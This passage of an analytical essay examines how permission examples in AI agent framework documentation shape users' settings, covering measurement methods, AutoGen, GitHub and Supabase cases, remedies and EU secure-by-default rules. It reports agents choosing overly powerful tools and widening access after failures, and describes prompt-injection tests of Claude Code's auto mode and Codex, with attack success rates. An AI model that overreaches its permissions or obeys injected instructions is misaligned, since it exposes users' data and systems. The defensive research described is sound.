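The active-choice group appears twice only for comparison. To find the main effect of effort, the author compares one click with manual editing under each label and averages the differences of 12 points (40 − 28) and 6 points (30 − 24), which gives 9 points. To find the main effect of endorsement, the author averages the differences between the labels, 10 points (40 − 30) and 4 points (28 − 24), which gives 7 points.

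The interaction is how much one factor changes the effect of the other. One click adds 12 points when the label is "recommended" but only 6 when it is "demonstration only", so the interaction is 6 points. In this invented case, people follow a recommendation more readily when they can do so immediately. If the interaction were zero, the one-click, "recommended" group would be at 34% instead of 40%.

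Interactions take many users to measure, because the estimate depends on differences between four groups. With these numbers, detecting the 7-point effect of endorsement would take about 330 users in each group, but detecting the 6-point interaction would take about 1,820. With only a few hundred users per group, an estimate of the interaction is a hint at most.

The active-choice group shows what people pick when they have to consider the question. Its rate of 22% suggests that the one-click, recommended example adds 18 points. But that rate is an imperfect measure of what users want, because the wording of the options and the act of asking can both influence them. The effort comparison is also imperfect, because a one-click button may itself look like a recommendation.

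### Before-and-after comparisons

Many authors can't show different pages to different readers, but they can compare new users before and after changing an example. Other things may change at the same time, so they also need a control group whose example stayed the same.

Suppose a vendor narrows the permission in its Python quickstart but not in its TypeScript one. With invented numbers, broad grants among new Python users fall from 30% to 24%, while those among new TypeScript users fall from 31% to 29%. The estimated effect of the change is:

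(24 − 30) − (29 − 31) = −4 points

This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the change, both groups would have moved by the same amount. The main source of error is an event that affects only one group, such as a popular Python course that teaches the narrower setting. A framework author can check whether the two groups had been moving together by comparing several months of data from before the change.

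Old copies of the example cause a different error. The previous version stays in tutorials, and a model trained on the old documentation may keep writing it, so some people in the "after" group still get the old value and the comparison usually understates the effect. The full effect may take a year or more to appear, as people update tutorials and move to newer models.

Anthropic's staggered switch to auto mode would allow a similar comparison between Claude Code plans, although it would measure the effect of a built-in default rather than an example. Three other changes show what such studies could and couldn't find.

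### AutoGen's move to Docker

AutoGen is a Microsoft framework in which agents can write and run code. Until early 2024, it ran this code directly on the host machine unless the user specified otherwise. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) announced that version 0.2.8 would run the code in a Docker container by default, which separates it from the rest of the machine. If Docker isn't running, AutoGen stops with an error, and the user has to start Docker or choose to run the code locally.

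The same post includes a line of configuration that users can copy to opt out, `"use_docker": False`. Microsoft made the default safer and published an example of the less safe setting at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effects. Microsoft doesn't report how many users copied the line.

Counting that line in public code would also be misleading. Before version 0.2.8, people didn't need it to run code locally. Afterwards they did, so the line would become more common even if nobody changed where their code ran. A researcher would need both the file and the AutoGen version to work out which setting applied. This is harder with later versions, because Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* describes a helper function that uses Docker if it is available and otherwise runs code locally with a warning.

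The "before" period is also an imperfect baseline, because some people may have added the line before the default changed. Release notes from one version earlier, reproduced by the software security service Safety CLI, included a warning about the change and instructions for disabling Docker explicitly.

### GitHub's read-only token

GitHub's change is much better suited to a natural experiment, in which a real event divides people into comparable groups. When a GitHub Actions workflow runs, GitHub gives it a temporary token that lets it act on the repository. GitHub (2021) added a setting that let owners make the token read-only, but kept read and write access as the default. GitHub (2023) then made read-only the default for new personal repositories and for new organisations outside enterprise accounts. Existing repositories kept their settings, and new repositories in existing organisations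 inherited the organisation's setting.

Researchers could compare personal repositories created just before and just after February 2023, when GitHub made read-only access the default for new ones. New repositories in older organisations could be the control group, since most of them presumably still inherited write access. This would measure the effect of a built-in default, not of an example. But the default also affects what examples do, because a pasted workflow with no permission line gets read-only access in a new personal repository and may get write access in an old one.

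No published study appears to have made this comparison, but there are figures from before and after the change. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reported that 99.8% of the 447,238 workflows examined had read and write access to the repository. After the change, Palo Alto Networks examined the 2,000 most popular public projects that used GitHub Actions and found that 80% set no permissions in their workflow files, and that 86% of those projects gave workflows more access than they needed.

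The new default didn't necessarily fail, however. Popular projects tend to be old, so the change wouldn't have applied to most of them. Subtracting 86% from 99.8% also wouldn't give the effect of the change, because Koishybayev and colleagues counted write access, while Palo Alto Networks counted access beyond what the workflow's components required. The figures are consistent with inertia but don't measure it well. GitHub reported that many workflows still had write access they didn't need because of their repositories' default settings.

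Outsiders would have trouble measuring the effect from workflow files alone. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) checked workflow files against recommended practices and found widespread gaps in how the files set permissions. When a file sets none, as in most of the projects that Palo Alto Networks examined, access depends on a repository or organisation setting. *Action Required* (Kubo, Kanei and colleagues, 2026), which studied 338,812 repositories, had to leave out security practices that depend on settings only owners can see. Palo Alto Networks got around this by reading workflow run logs, which list the token's actual permissions.

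### Supabase's read-only example

Supabase, a database company, changed an example configuration, apparently without changing the default behind it. Its MCP server gives an agent access to a customer's databases, including write access unless the user adds a read-only option. In July 2025, its documentation included that option in the configuration for users to copy. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the documentation: "The configuration below uses read-only, project-scoped mode by default."

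In October 2025, Supabase (2025) launched an online version of the server and told users they needed only a single web address to connect. The address had no read-only option and no limit to one project. As of July 2026, Supabase's GitHub page still recommended read-only mode by default, but the configuration near the top of the page left it out. The company's main documentation advised read-only mode for people who must connect to real data. Its example for automated testing limited the agent to one project but still allowed it to write.

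Supabase could probably measure the result from its own records, because the read-only option is part of the address that each user's software connects to. It hasn't published the share of connections that use it. Even with that figure, a simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret:

- The new server worked with web products such as ChatGPT, which may have brought in different kinds of users.
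- Supabase added a panel that lets users set options before they copy the address. It may lead more people to choose read-only mode, although Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of the documentation on Snap's site, shows a preset address without it.
- Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes months of public discussion after a security company showed how an attacker could use the server to extract private data. The publicity may have made users more cautious just before the example changed.

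Old copies are also still online. Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants*, a page in a catalogue of MCP servers, shows the earlier configuration with the read-only option. The outdated example is the safer one here, so people who copy it would make the newer example look less permissive than it is.

The closest available outcome data is a forum post about Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. A member of the team that maintains the Supabase MCP server, mattrossman-supabase, in *[MCP Store] Update Supabase MCP listing to use remote server*, reported heavy traffic from Antigravity through the older version of the server. He thought this was probably because Antigravity's built-in store still listed the older setup. If so, many users took the configuration they were offered, even though Supabase recommended another. The post gives no numbers and is about how users connected, not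 whether the agent could write data.

### Looking for traces of copying

An author can also make an example easier to recognise by adding a marker that doesn't affect how the program runs, such as an unusual label. If that label turns up in users' configurations, they almost certainly got it from the example, directly or through someone else's copy. The non-existent permission in Android's documentation was such a marker by accident.

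OpenAI's quickstart labels its server `openai_docs`, and a developer who changes only the address will leave that label on an unrelated server. If the `"never"` setting is still there too, the developer has probably carried the permission over to a server it wasn't written for. An author who changes the label whenever the example changes could also tell which version a file was copied from.

The main source of error is that people rename or delete markers, especially when they adapt code carefully, so the users who remain in the count may be the least careful ones. A marker also can't show whether a person read the page, found the code in a tutorial or got it from a model that had learned it. And it measures copying rather than the example's effect, because some people who copied the permission would have chosen it anyway.

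Text matching needs no preparation, so researchers can use it on existing files. It worked for skills because two people are unlikely to write the same long document independently. A permission is much shorter, and many developers could write `"require_approval": "never"` without seeing any example. Coincidental matches are therefore the main source of error, though researchers can reduce them by also matching the lines around the permission.

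A framework author could start with *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, which has 472 settings entries with the dates when developers created them. But if a documentation change split those entries evenly into "before" and "after", a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points, and smaller differences would often go undetected. The dataset also leaves out tutorials, projects less than 18 months old, and projects with fewer than 352 commits, and people probably paste quickstart code most often into new projects. It contains the files as they stood in March 2026, so researchers would have to retrieve earlier versions from each project's history.

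Researchers can also detect copying when an example contains an arbitrary number. Suppose an example limits an agent to 37 tool calls, and researchers find 500 configurations with a limit of 37 but only about 10 each with 36 and 38. Without the example, about 10 users would probably have chosen 37 as well, so roughly 490 of the 500 probably copied it.

This method only works if the number in the example is arbitrary. Some people would choose a round limit such as 50 on their own, and mistaking them for people who copied the example is the method's main source of error. Permissions are usually words such as `"never"`, so clustering can show that people copied the block around a permission, but not that they would have chosen a different permission without the example. People who change the number but keep the permission won't appear in the count.

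### Comparing granted and used permissions

A framework author can also compare the permissions an agent has with the ones it uses. If an agent has permission to run any shell command but only runs `npm test` and `git diff` over 90 days, two narrow rules would have been enough. A large gap between granted and used permissions suggests that the user didn't fit the permissions to the task. Felt and colleagues found a similar gap in many Android apps.

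*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) made this comparison for GitHub workflows, which consist of jobs whose steps all share the same permissions. The latest version of the analysis uses data from October 2026 on 12,915 jobs. In 46.3% of them, at least one step had a permission that only another step needed. This figure isn't comparable with the 99.8% from 2022, because a job can have exactly the permissions it needs as a whole and still count as overprivileged.

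The result also depends heavily on which permissions are counted. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 jobs from this overprivileged group and found that 38 had a step that didn't use everything it was allowed. When they ignored three permissions to read information that anyone can already see in a public repository, the number fell to 14.

The main source of error is that a permission may be necessary but rarely used. One component in these workflows opens a request to merge code only if the job has changed files. A researcher who watched a run with no changes would wrongly conclude that the component didn't need permission to open one. Watching for longer helps, but an agent may need some permissions only in an emergency.

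The opposite error is also possible with AI agents, because an agent may use more access than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that six of the eleven models tested chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time when a less powerful one was sufficient, and that many switched to broader tools after a tool failed. A log of such an agent's actions would make a broad grant look necessary when a narrower one would have worked.

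Even an accurate comparison shows only how much unnecessary access users grant. To find out whether an example caused them to grant it, the author still has to compare users who saw different examples.

### Protecting users' data

Most of these methods require information about users' settings, which can be sensitive. An allow rule may contain a customer's name, the address of an internal server or a password typed into a command. The author doesn't need these details to measure the example's effect, so the framework can classify the permission on the user's device and send only the result ("broad" or "narrow"), the version of the example and the date of measurement.

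GitHub's tool for finding unnecessary workflow permissions works similarly. It runs a local monitor that records which permissions a workflow uses and recommends a smaller set, without sending information to third parties.

To follow users from day 1 to day 90, the author needs a way to link each user's three results. A random identifier created just for the test is enough, and the author can delete it when the test ends. In the European Union, this would also help a vendor comply with the GDPR's rule against collecting more personal data than a purpose requires.

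Users who turn off data collection may be more cautious about permissions than everyone else, so the share of broad grants in the remaining data could be too high. In a randomised test, the comparison between groups should still be fair for the users who share data, as long as the example doesn't affect who opts out. The author can check whether the opt-out rate is about the same in both groups.

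An author who wants stronger protection can have the software add random errors to the answers. Suppose each user's device reports the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. Nobody can be sure what any one user's setting is, but the author can still recover the overall share:

true share = (reported share − 0.25) ÷ 0.5

If 40% of the reports are "broad", the true share is about 30%, and if 37.5% are, it is about 25%. A 5-point difference between the groups therefore appears as only 2.5 points in the reported data, so the test needs about 6,000 users per group instead of 1,250. A large vendor could run a test that size, but a small open-source project might have to ask a few hundred volunteers for their real settings and accept that it can detect only large effects.

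## What can framework authors do about it?

Framework authors can change the example, make users choose a permission, warn them about broad ones, or limit what a broad permission does after someone copies it. No vendor appears to have published a test of any of these remedies on permission examples, so most of the evidence comes from savings plans and programming experiments.

### Narrow examples

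The most direct remedy is to replace a broad example with a narrow one that still runs when pasted. Users then get a narrow setting without having to work it out, people who take the example as advice get better advice, and inertia helps keep the narrow value in place. OpenAI's MCP quickstart could use this configuration:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "openai_docs",
  "server_url": "<address of the server>",
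  "allowed_tools": ["search_openai_docs"],
  "require_approval": {
    "never": { "tool_names": ["search_openai_docs"] }
  }
}
```

The model can now use only the search tool, and only that tool can skip approval. The program should run as before, because OpenAI uses the same query later in its guide with only the search tool available. That later example keeps `"require_approval": "never"`, which is just as safe until somebody edits it. Going by OpenAI's documentation, the three versions should behave like this when a developer adapts them:

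| Configuration | Developer switches to another server | Developer also wants a tool that can change data |
|---|---|---|
| `"never"` alone | Every tool runs without approval | It runs without approval |
| `"never"` with `allowed_tools` | No tool is available unless its name is on the list | Once on the list, it runs without approval |
| `allowed_tools` with a named exemption | No tool is available unless its name is on the list | Once on the list, it needs approval |

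Limiting exemptions to named tools doesn't give complete protection. OpenAI's guide lists a tool called `search` for Dropbox, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and SharePoint, so an exemption written for one service could also apply to another. Read-only tools carry some risk too, because a search query can send private information to the server.

*OpenAI API*, a documentation page from the compliance software company Probo, gives an example of this approach. It connects a model to Probo's MCP server, allows a single read-only tool and skips approval. Directly below the code, Probo explains that skipping approval is acceptable only because the list contains one read-only tool. A second version names three read-only tools in both settings, as in the configuration above. The example is barely longer than OpenAI's, but nobody has measured whether people who copy it end up granting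 narrower permissions.

Probo also prevents an agent from exceeding the permissions of its access token, the credential that lets a program connect, or those of the person who created the token. If a vendor issued read-only tokens unless the user asked for more, a copied `"never"` would be much less dangerous, since the server would refuse any change. This would also protect people who copied an old example, once they needed a new token.

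Narrow examples take more work to maintain. The author has to know which tools only read data, and the example stops working if the server renames one of them. Running every documentation example automatically before each release would catch most of these failures.

Deciding what counts as narrow is harder for shell commands. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, the documentation for the coding agent Agentforce Vibes, advises users to approve specific command patterns and notes that broad ones such as `git *` give the agent more autonomy. But the agent's built-in list of approved commands has a category for Node, npm and pnpm, which can run other code. Anthropic treats permission to use the "run" commands of package managers such as npm as equivalent to permission to run anything. If Salesforce's category includes those commands, then by that standard its list lets the agent run anything.

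A framework can also generate narrow rules from a user's own work. Claude Code has a command that scans recent sessions and proposes allow rules for the most common read-only commands. These rules should suit the project better than any preset example, but the user has to work without them for a while first.

### Asking users to choose

An active choice gives users no preset to copy or take as advice. It also stops them from putting off the decision, but everyone has to make the effort to decide.

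*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a natural experiment at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, the company used active choice, giving new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. It then switched to a telephone system, under which employees stayed out of the plan unless they called. After three months, 69% of those who had to choose had joined, compared with 41% of those hired the following year under the telephone system. The gap fell to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half.

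The choices don't seem to have been careless. On average, employees who had to decide in their first month chose contribution rates similar to the ones employees under the telephone system reached after thirty months. But this was not a randomised experiment, and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time. Carroll and colleagues believe most of those changes made joining more attractive, which would have hidden part of the benefit of active choice. They also couldn't separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of replacing paper with a telephone.

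About 95% of employees returned the form even though ignoring it carried no formal penalty. Carroll and colleagues think this was because it came in a packet with legally required forms and because the personnel department reminded people who forgot. A framework author could similarly put the permission question in a step that users have to complete anyway, such as the command that creates a project.

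Forced choice can also do worse than a good default. In Carroll and colleagues' model, it works best when people procrastinate a great deal and need different things. A default is better when most people need much the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows more than they do. A simplified version of the comparison, which isn't their model, is that forced choice is better if:

(m − e) × L > c

Here m is the share of users who would stay with an unsuitable default, e is the share who would pick an unsuitable setting if they had to choose, L is the harm from an unsuitable setting and c is the effort of choosing. Suppose m is 30%, e is 10% and an unsuitable setting is as bad as losing an hour. Asking is worthwhile if it takes less than 12 minutes. If e were 35% instead, the default would be better however quick the question was. The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but an overly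 broad permission can do far more damage than an overly narrow one, so the author should also consider which mistakes users are likely to make.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking employees how much they want to save, which they probably know, while giving them a default investment fund, which experts are better at choosing. Agent frameworks could divide permission decisions in a similar way. Most developers can answer "Will this agent only read customer records, or also change them?" even if they don't know what `require_approval` accepts. The framework can then write the permission based on their answer.

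This would still protect users only at the start, because people who choose to be asked may later approve most of the unrequested actions, as happened in Yan's experiment.

Framework authors can require an active choice with less work by replacing `"never"` with a placeholder such as `"CHOOSE_BEFORE_RUNNING"`, which the software rejects with an error that lists the options. The example then no longer runs when pasted, and a developer in a hurry may enter whichever value removes the error. An AI agent that writes the configuration might fill in the placeholder without asking the user.

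A placeholder also has to stop the program if the user doesn't fill it in, and an empty value may not do that. In *Response API*, a bug report on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes passing an empty list of tools that could skip approval. The developer expected every tool to still need approval, but the API stopped requesting approval altogether. OpenAI may have changed this since, but framework authors should check how their software handles an empty value before they put one in an example.

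### Labels and warnings

Labels mainly address the impression that an example is a recommendation. Agentforce Vibes has three modes called "Ask every time", "Run safe defaults" and "Bypass (trust all)", and Salesforce recommends starting with "Run safe defaults". Users who can see which setting the vendor recommends have less reason to infer a recommendation from an example. A label such as "for demonstration only" gives them no recommended setting to use instead, and the disclosure experiments suggest it would weaken the example's influence but not remove it.

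Warnings that include a replacement also reduce effort. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, built such warnings into PyCrypto, a Python encryption library. When a program used a weak method, a console message gave the file and line, an explanation of the risk, instructions for turning the warning off and, where possible, secure code to use instead.

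The researchers randomly gave developers either this version or the ordinary library, and 53 of them completed two encryption tasks. In the group with warnings, 11 insecure solutions triggered a warning, and developers fixed 8 of them. In the other group, developers made only 1 of 22 comparable solutions secure. Only 3 of the 8 fixes used the suggested code as written. In the other 5, developers chose a different secure option, and at least 2 of these developers seem to have had trouble getting the suggested code to work.

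The difference is very large, but the experiment may exaggerate how well warnings would work in ordinary projects:

- Five other developers left the study after seeing a warning. If none of them would have fixed their code, the success rate would be nearer half than three quarters, although people also left the group without warnings.
- The instructions said that powerful opponents might seize and hack the app's users' devices, so participants had more reason than usual to think about security.
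- Gorski and colleagues didn't test whether developers would start to ignore the warnings after seeing them many times.
- The warnings covered only half of the insecure solutions in the group that could receive them.

*Listen to Developers* (2020), a later study of security warnings, adds that earlier designs, including this one, relied on research about ordinary computer users and on experts' opinions, without considering what developers wanted. A different design might therefore work better.

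Nobody appears to have compared warnings like these with notes in documentation on the same task, but the warnings have some clear advantages. Developers read a note before the program works, when they mainly want to get it running, and the note isn't copied along with the code. A warning in the software appears while they are working on the relevant line. It can also reach people who got the code from an old tutorial or an AI agent, provided they have a recent version of the software.

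For permissions, a warning might tell the developer that an agent can use all 12 tools on a server without approval, including one that issues refunds, and offer a line of code that exempts only the read-only tools from approval. The main difficulty is false alarms. Gorski and colleagues could treat every use of a weak encryption method as a problem, even a deliberate one, but a broad permission may be reasonable. A warning about every `"never"` would appear each time someone ran OpenAI's quickstart as intended. Developers who see too many unnecessary warnings will probably stop reading them, as many users already have with approval prompts. A warning that appears only when the agent can change data or read private records would be more useful, but the software has to know what each tool does.

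### Reaching permissions that users have already copied

Correcting an example on a documentation page changes only what later readers copy, because configurations already copied into users' projects don't update with the page. Copies that other people have published also stay online. In the source code of its OpenAI package, LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, includes an example that sets approval to `"never"` for a dice-rolling server. The comment around the example links to OpenAI's documentation, but correcting that documentation wouldn't change the versions of the package that LangChain has already released.

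Vendors can also repeat a permission across their own documentation, as OpenAI does in its two MCP guides. An author who wants to correct a permission should search every guide, package and template, not just the quickstart.

#### Checks for broad rules

A framework can check users' files for broad permissions, wherever those permissions came from. Claude Code's auto mode does this and sets aside broad allow rules. The check requires no action from users, so it works even if they never revise their settings.

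Anthropic acknowledges that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. A check can also flag harmless rules, as Kapner and colleagues' program initially did with `find`. Auto mode sets the broad rules aside only temporarily, but a framework could offer to replace them permanently.

#### Organisation-wide settings

An organisation can set permissions centrally so that its members don't have to choose them. The health company Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and Anthropic reports that the company no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of approved commands. Central settings can also block particular actions. Anthropic says deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode, so they can protect a few critical systems even from users who have turned off most prompts.

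With central settings, one administrator's mistake affects everyone, and different teams may need different permissions. Central settings also don't help developers who work alone, who may rely on examples the most.

#### Grants that expire

Framework authors can make permissions expire, so that a broad permission no longer stays in place unless the user acts to keep it. Claude Code already does this with the tools a skill approves in advance, which need approval again after the user's next message. Rules in a settings file could have longer limits. If a developer needs a permission for three days but would otherwise leave it in place for a year, a 30-day limit ends it 335 days sooner.

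The best available evidence comes from the end of the Afghan savings experiment, where asking everyone to choose again removed about two thirds of the gap between the two default groups. But that was a single request about an important decision. If a framework asked developers to renew dozens of rules every month, many would probably approve them all without looking. Expiry could also stop an agent that runs overnight, so the framework should ask for renewal before the rule lapses, while the user is present.

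#### Removing unused permissions

A framework can ask for fewer renewals if it tracks which permissions the agent uses. It could then leave active permissions in place and suggest removing any that the agent hasn't used for, say, 60 days. Some of the unused ones will be for rare emergencies, so the user needs an easy way to restore them.

How the framework makes the suggestion probably matters a great deal. Carroll and colleagues examined a survey about retirement saving that researchers had sent to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their company's plan. Of the 123 who answered, and so must have thought about the plan, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of the others. The two groups may have differed, but a reminder alone doesn't seem to have achieved much.

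A ready-made choice worked much better. In a programme called Quick Enrollment, some employees could join by signing and posting back a card with a contribution rate and investments already selected. Others used a simplified website. Participation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in without a preselected option. A prompt that shows a narrower set of permissions and applies it with a click is more like the postcard, whereas a general "review your permissions" prompt is like the survey. GitHub's workflow monitor already does part of what the narrower prompt would do.

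#### Templates that can be updated

An author can also give each template a version number and have the framework check for newer versions. If the user hasn't edited the file, the framework can replace it. If they have, the framework can show the changed permission and let them accept only that change, since replacing the whole file would delete their edits.

Template updates need to reach existing copies automatically, since many of the unedited copies of skills in Gao and colleagues' study had missed updates. However, automatic updates let whoever controls the template change permissions on many computers at once. A safe system would automatically install changes that narrow a permission and ask the user before installing any that widen it. Even narrowing a permission can break a working agent, so users would need a way to undo updates.

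### Would users bypass everything?

A framework author could object that narrow examples make quickstarts fail, and that frustrated users will then turn off every safeguard. Claude Code's usage figures partly support this objection, and Anthropic reports that approval fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing permission checks entirely. In Acar and colleagues' experiment, people limited to the official documentation also finished fewer tasks.

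But a narrow example doesn't necessarily lead to more approval requests. The rewritten OpenAI quickstart would run without stopping, because it exempts the one tool it needs. If the developer then adds a tool that changes data, the program would receive an approval request that it can't handle. The vendor could provide code for handling that request directly below the quickstart. This would make the page longer, but developers would be less likely to go back to `"never"` just to get their program working again.

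A sandbox reduces the need for approvals by limiting the damage a command can do. It takes some setup, as AutoGen's users found when their programs began to require Docker. It also can't reverse a refund or recall an email that the agent has already sent through an MCP server on the internet. For such servers, a restricted access token can limit what the agent is able to do.

Automated review reduces interruptions. In Claude Code's auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. The software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At Gusto, only about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had any blocks.

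Tests that Anthropic commissioned also suggest that automated review makes agents safer. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Codex's automated review. The results for Claude models are weaker evidence about the effect of review. None of the 720 attempts against them in auto mode succeeded, but only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode.

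Reviewers still miss some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were unusually malicious, so the figures don't predict how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

For coding agents, sandboxes and automated review together resolve much of the objection, because users can have fewer interruptions without giving up all protection. They may also make the permission in an example matter less. But when a developer's own agent calls an MCP server with approval set to `"never"`, nothing reviews the call unless the developer or the server's owner has added a check.

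### Secure-by-default rules

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. Where applicable, and based on a risk assessment, manufacturers must supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a custom-made product.

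Most of these requirements don't apply yet. Reporting obligations began on September 11, 2026, but the main obligations start on December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The Commission published non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples in July 2026. The Commission's page on putting the law into practice, *Cyber Resilience Act*, lists further technical standards for October 2027, so manufacturers may get more detail only weeks before the main deadline.

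The Act will not cover every agent framework. It applies to software supplied as part of a commercial activity, even if the software is free, according to the copy of the text on Springlex (2024). Sorena, which publishes answers to common questions about the Act, reports that regular releases alone don't make an open-source project commercial. Under the Commission's draft guidance from March 2026, that depended on whether people have to pay for access to the software, including its maintenance and support. The Act would therefore probably cover a company's paid coding agent but not a volunteer's collection of free templates.

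For a product that the Act covers, the built-in default is clearly part of the configuration it comes with. A settings file or cloud role that the product generates during setup probably is too. A code sample on a web page is less clearly part of that configuration, because it configures nothing until the user copies it.

Another part of the Act may be more relevant to documentation. It requires manufacturers to provide instructions for secure use, which can be online, and to tell users about significant security risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Copying a quickstart's permissions to a server with private data seems easy to foresee, so a regulator could argue that the documentation has to warn about it, or that an unsafe example contradicts the secure-use instructions. This is only one possible reading, since the requirements don't mention sample code.

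In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published voluntary guidance that describes a product as secure by default if it resists common attacks as delivered, without extra charge or configuration. This concerns the built-in default more than examples. But CISA also encourages manufacturers to replace "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of making a safe product less strict. A framework author could apply this to documentation by starting with the narrow example and putting `"never"` further down, next to an explanation of what it allows.
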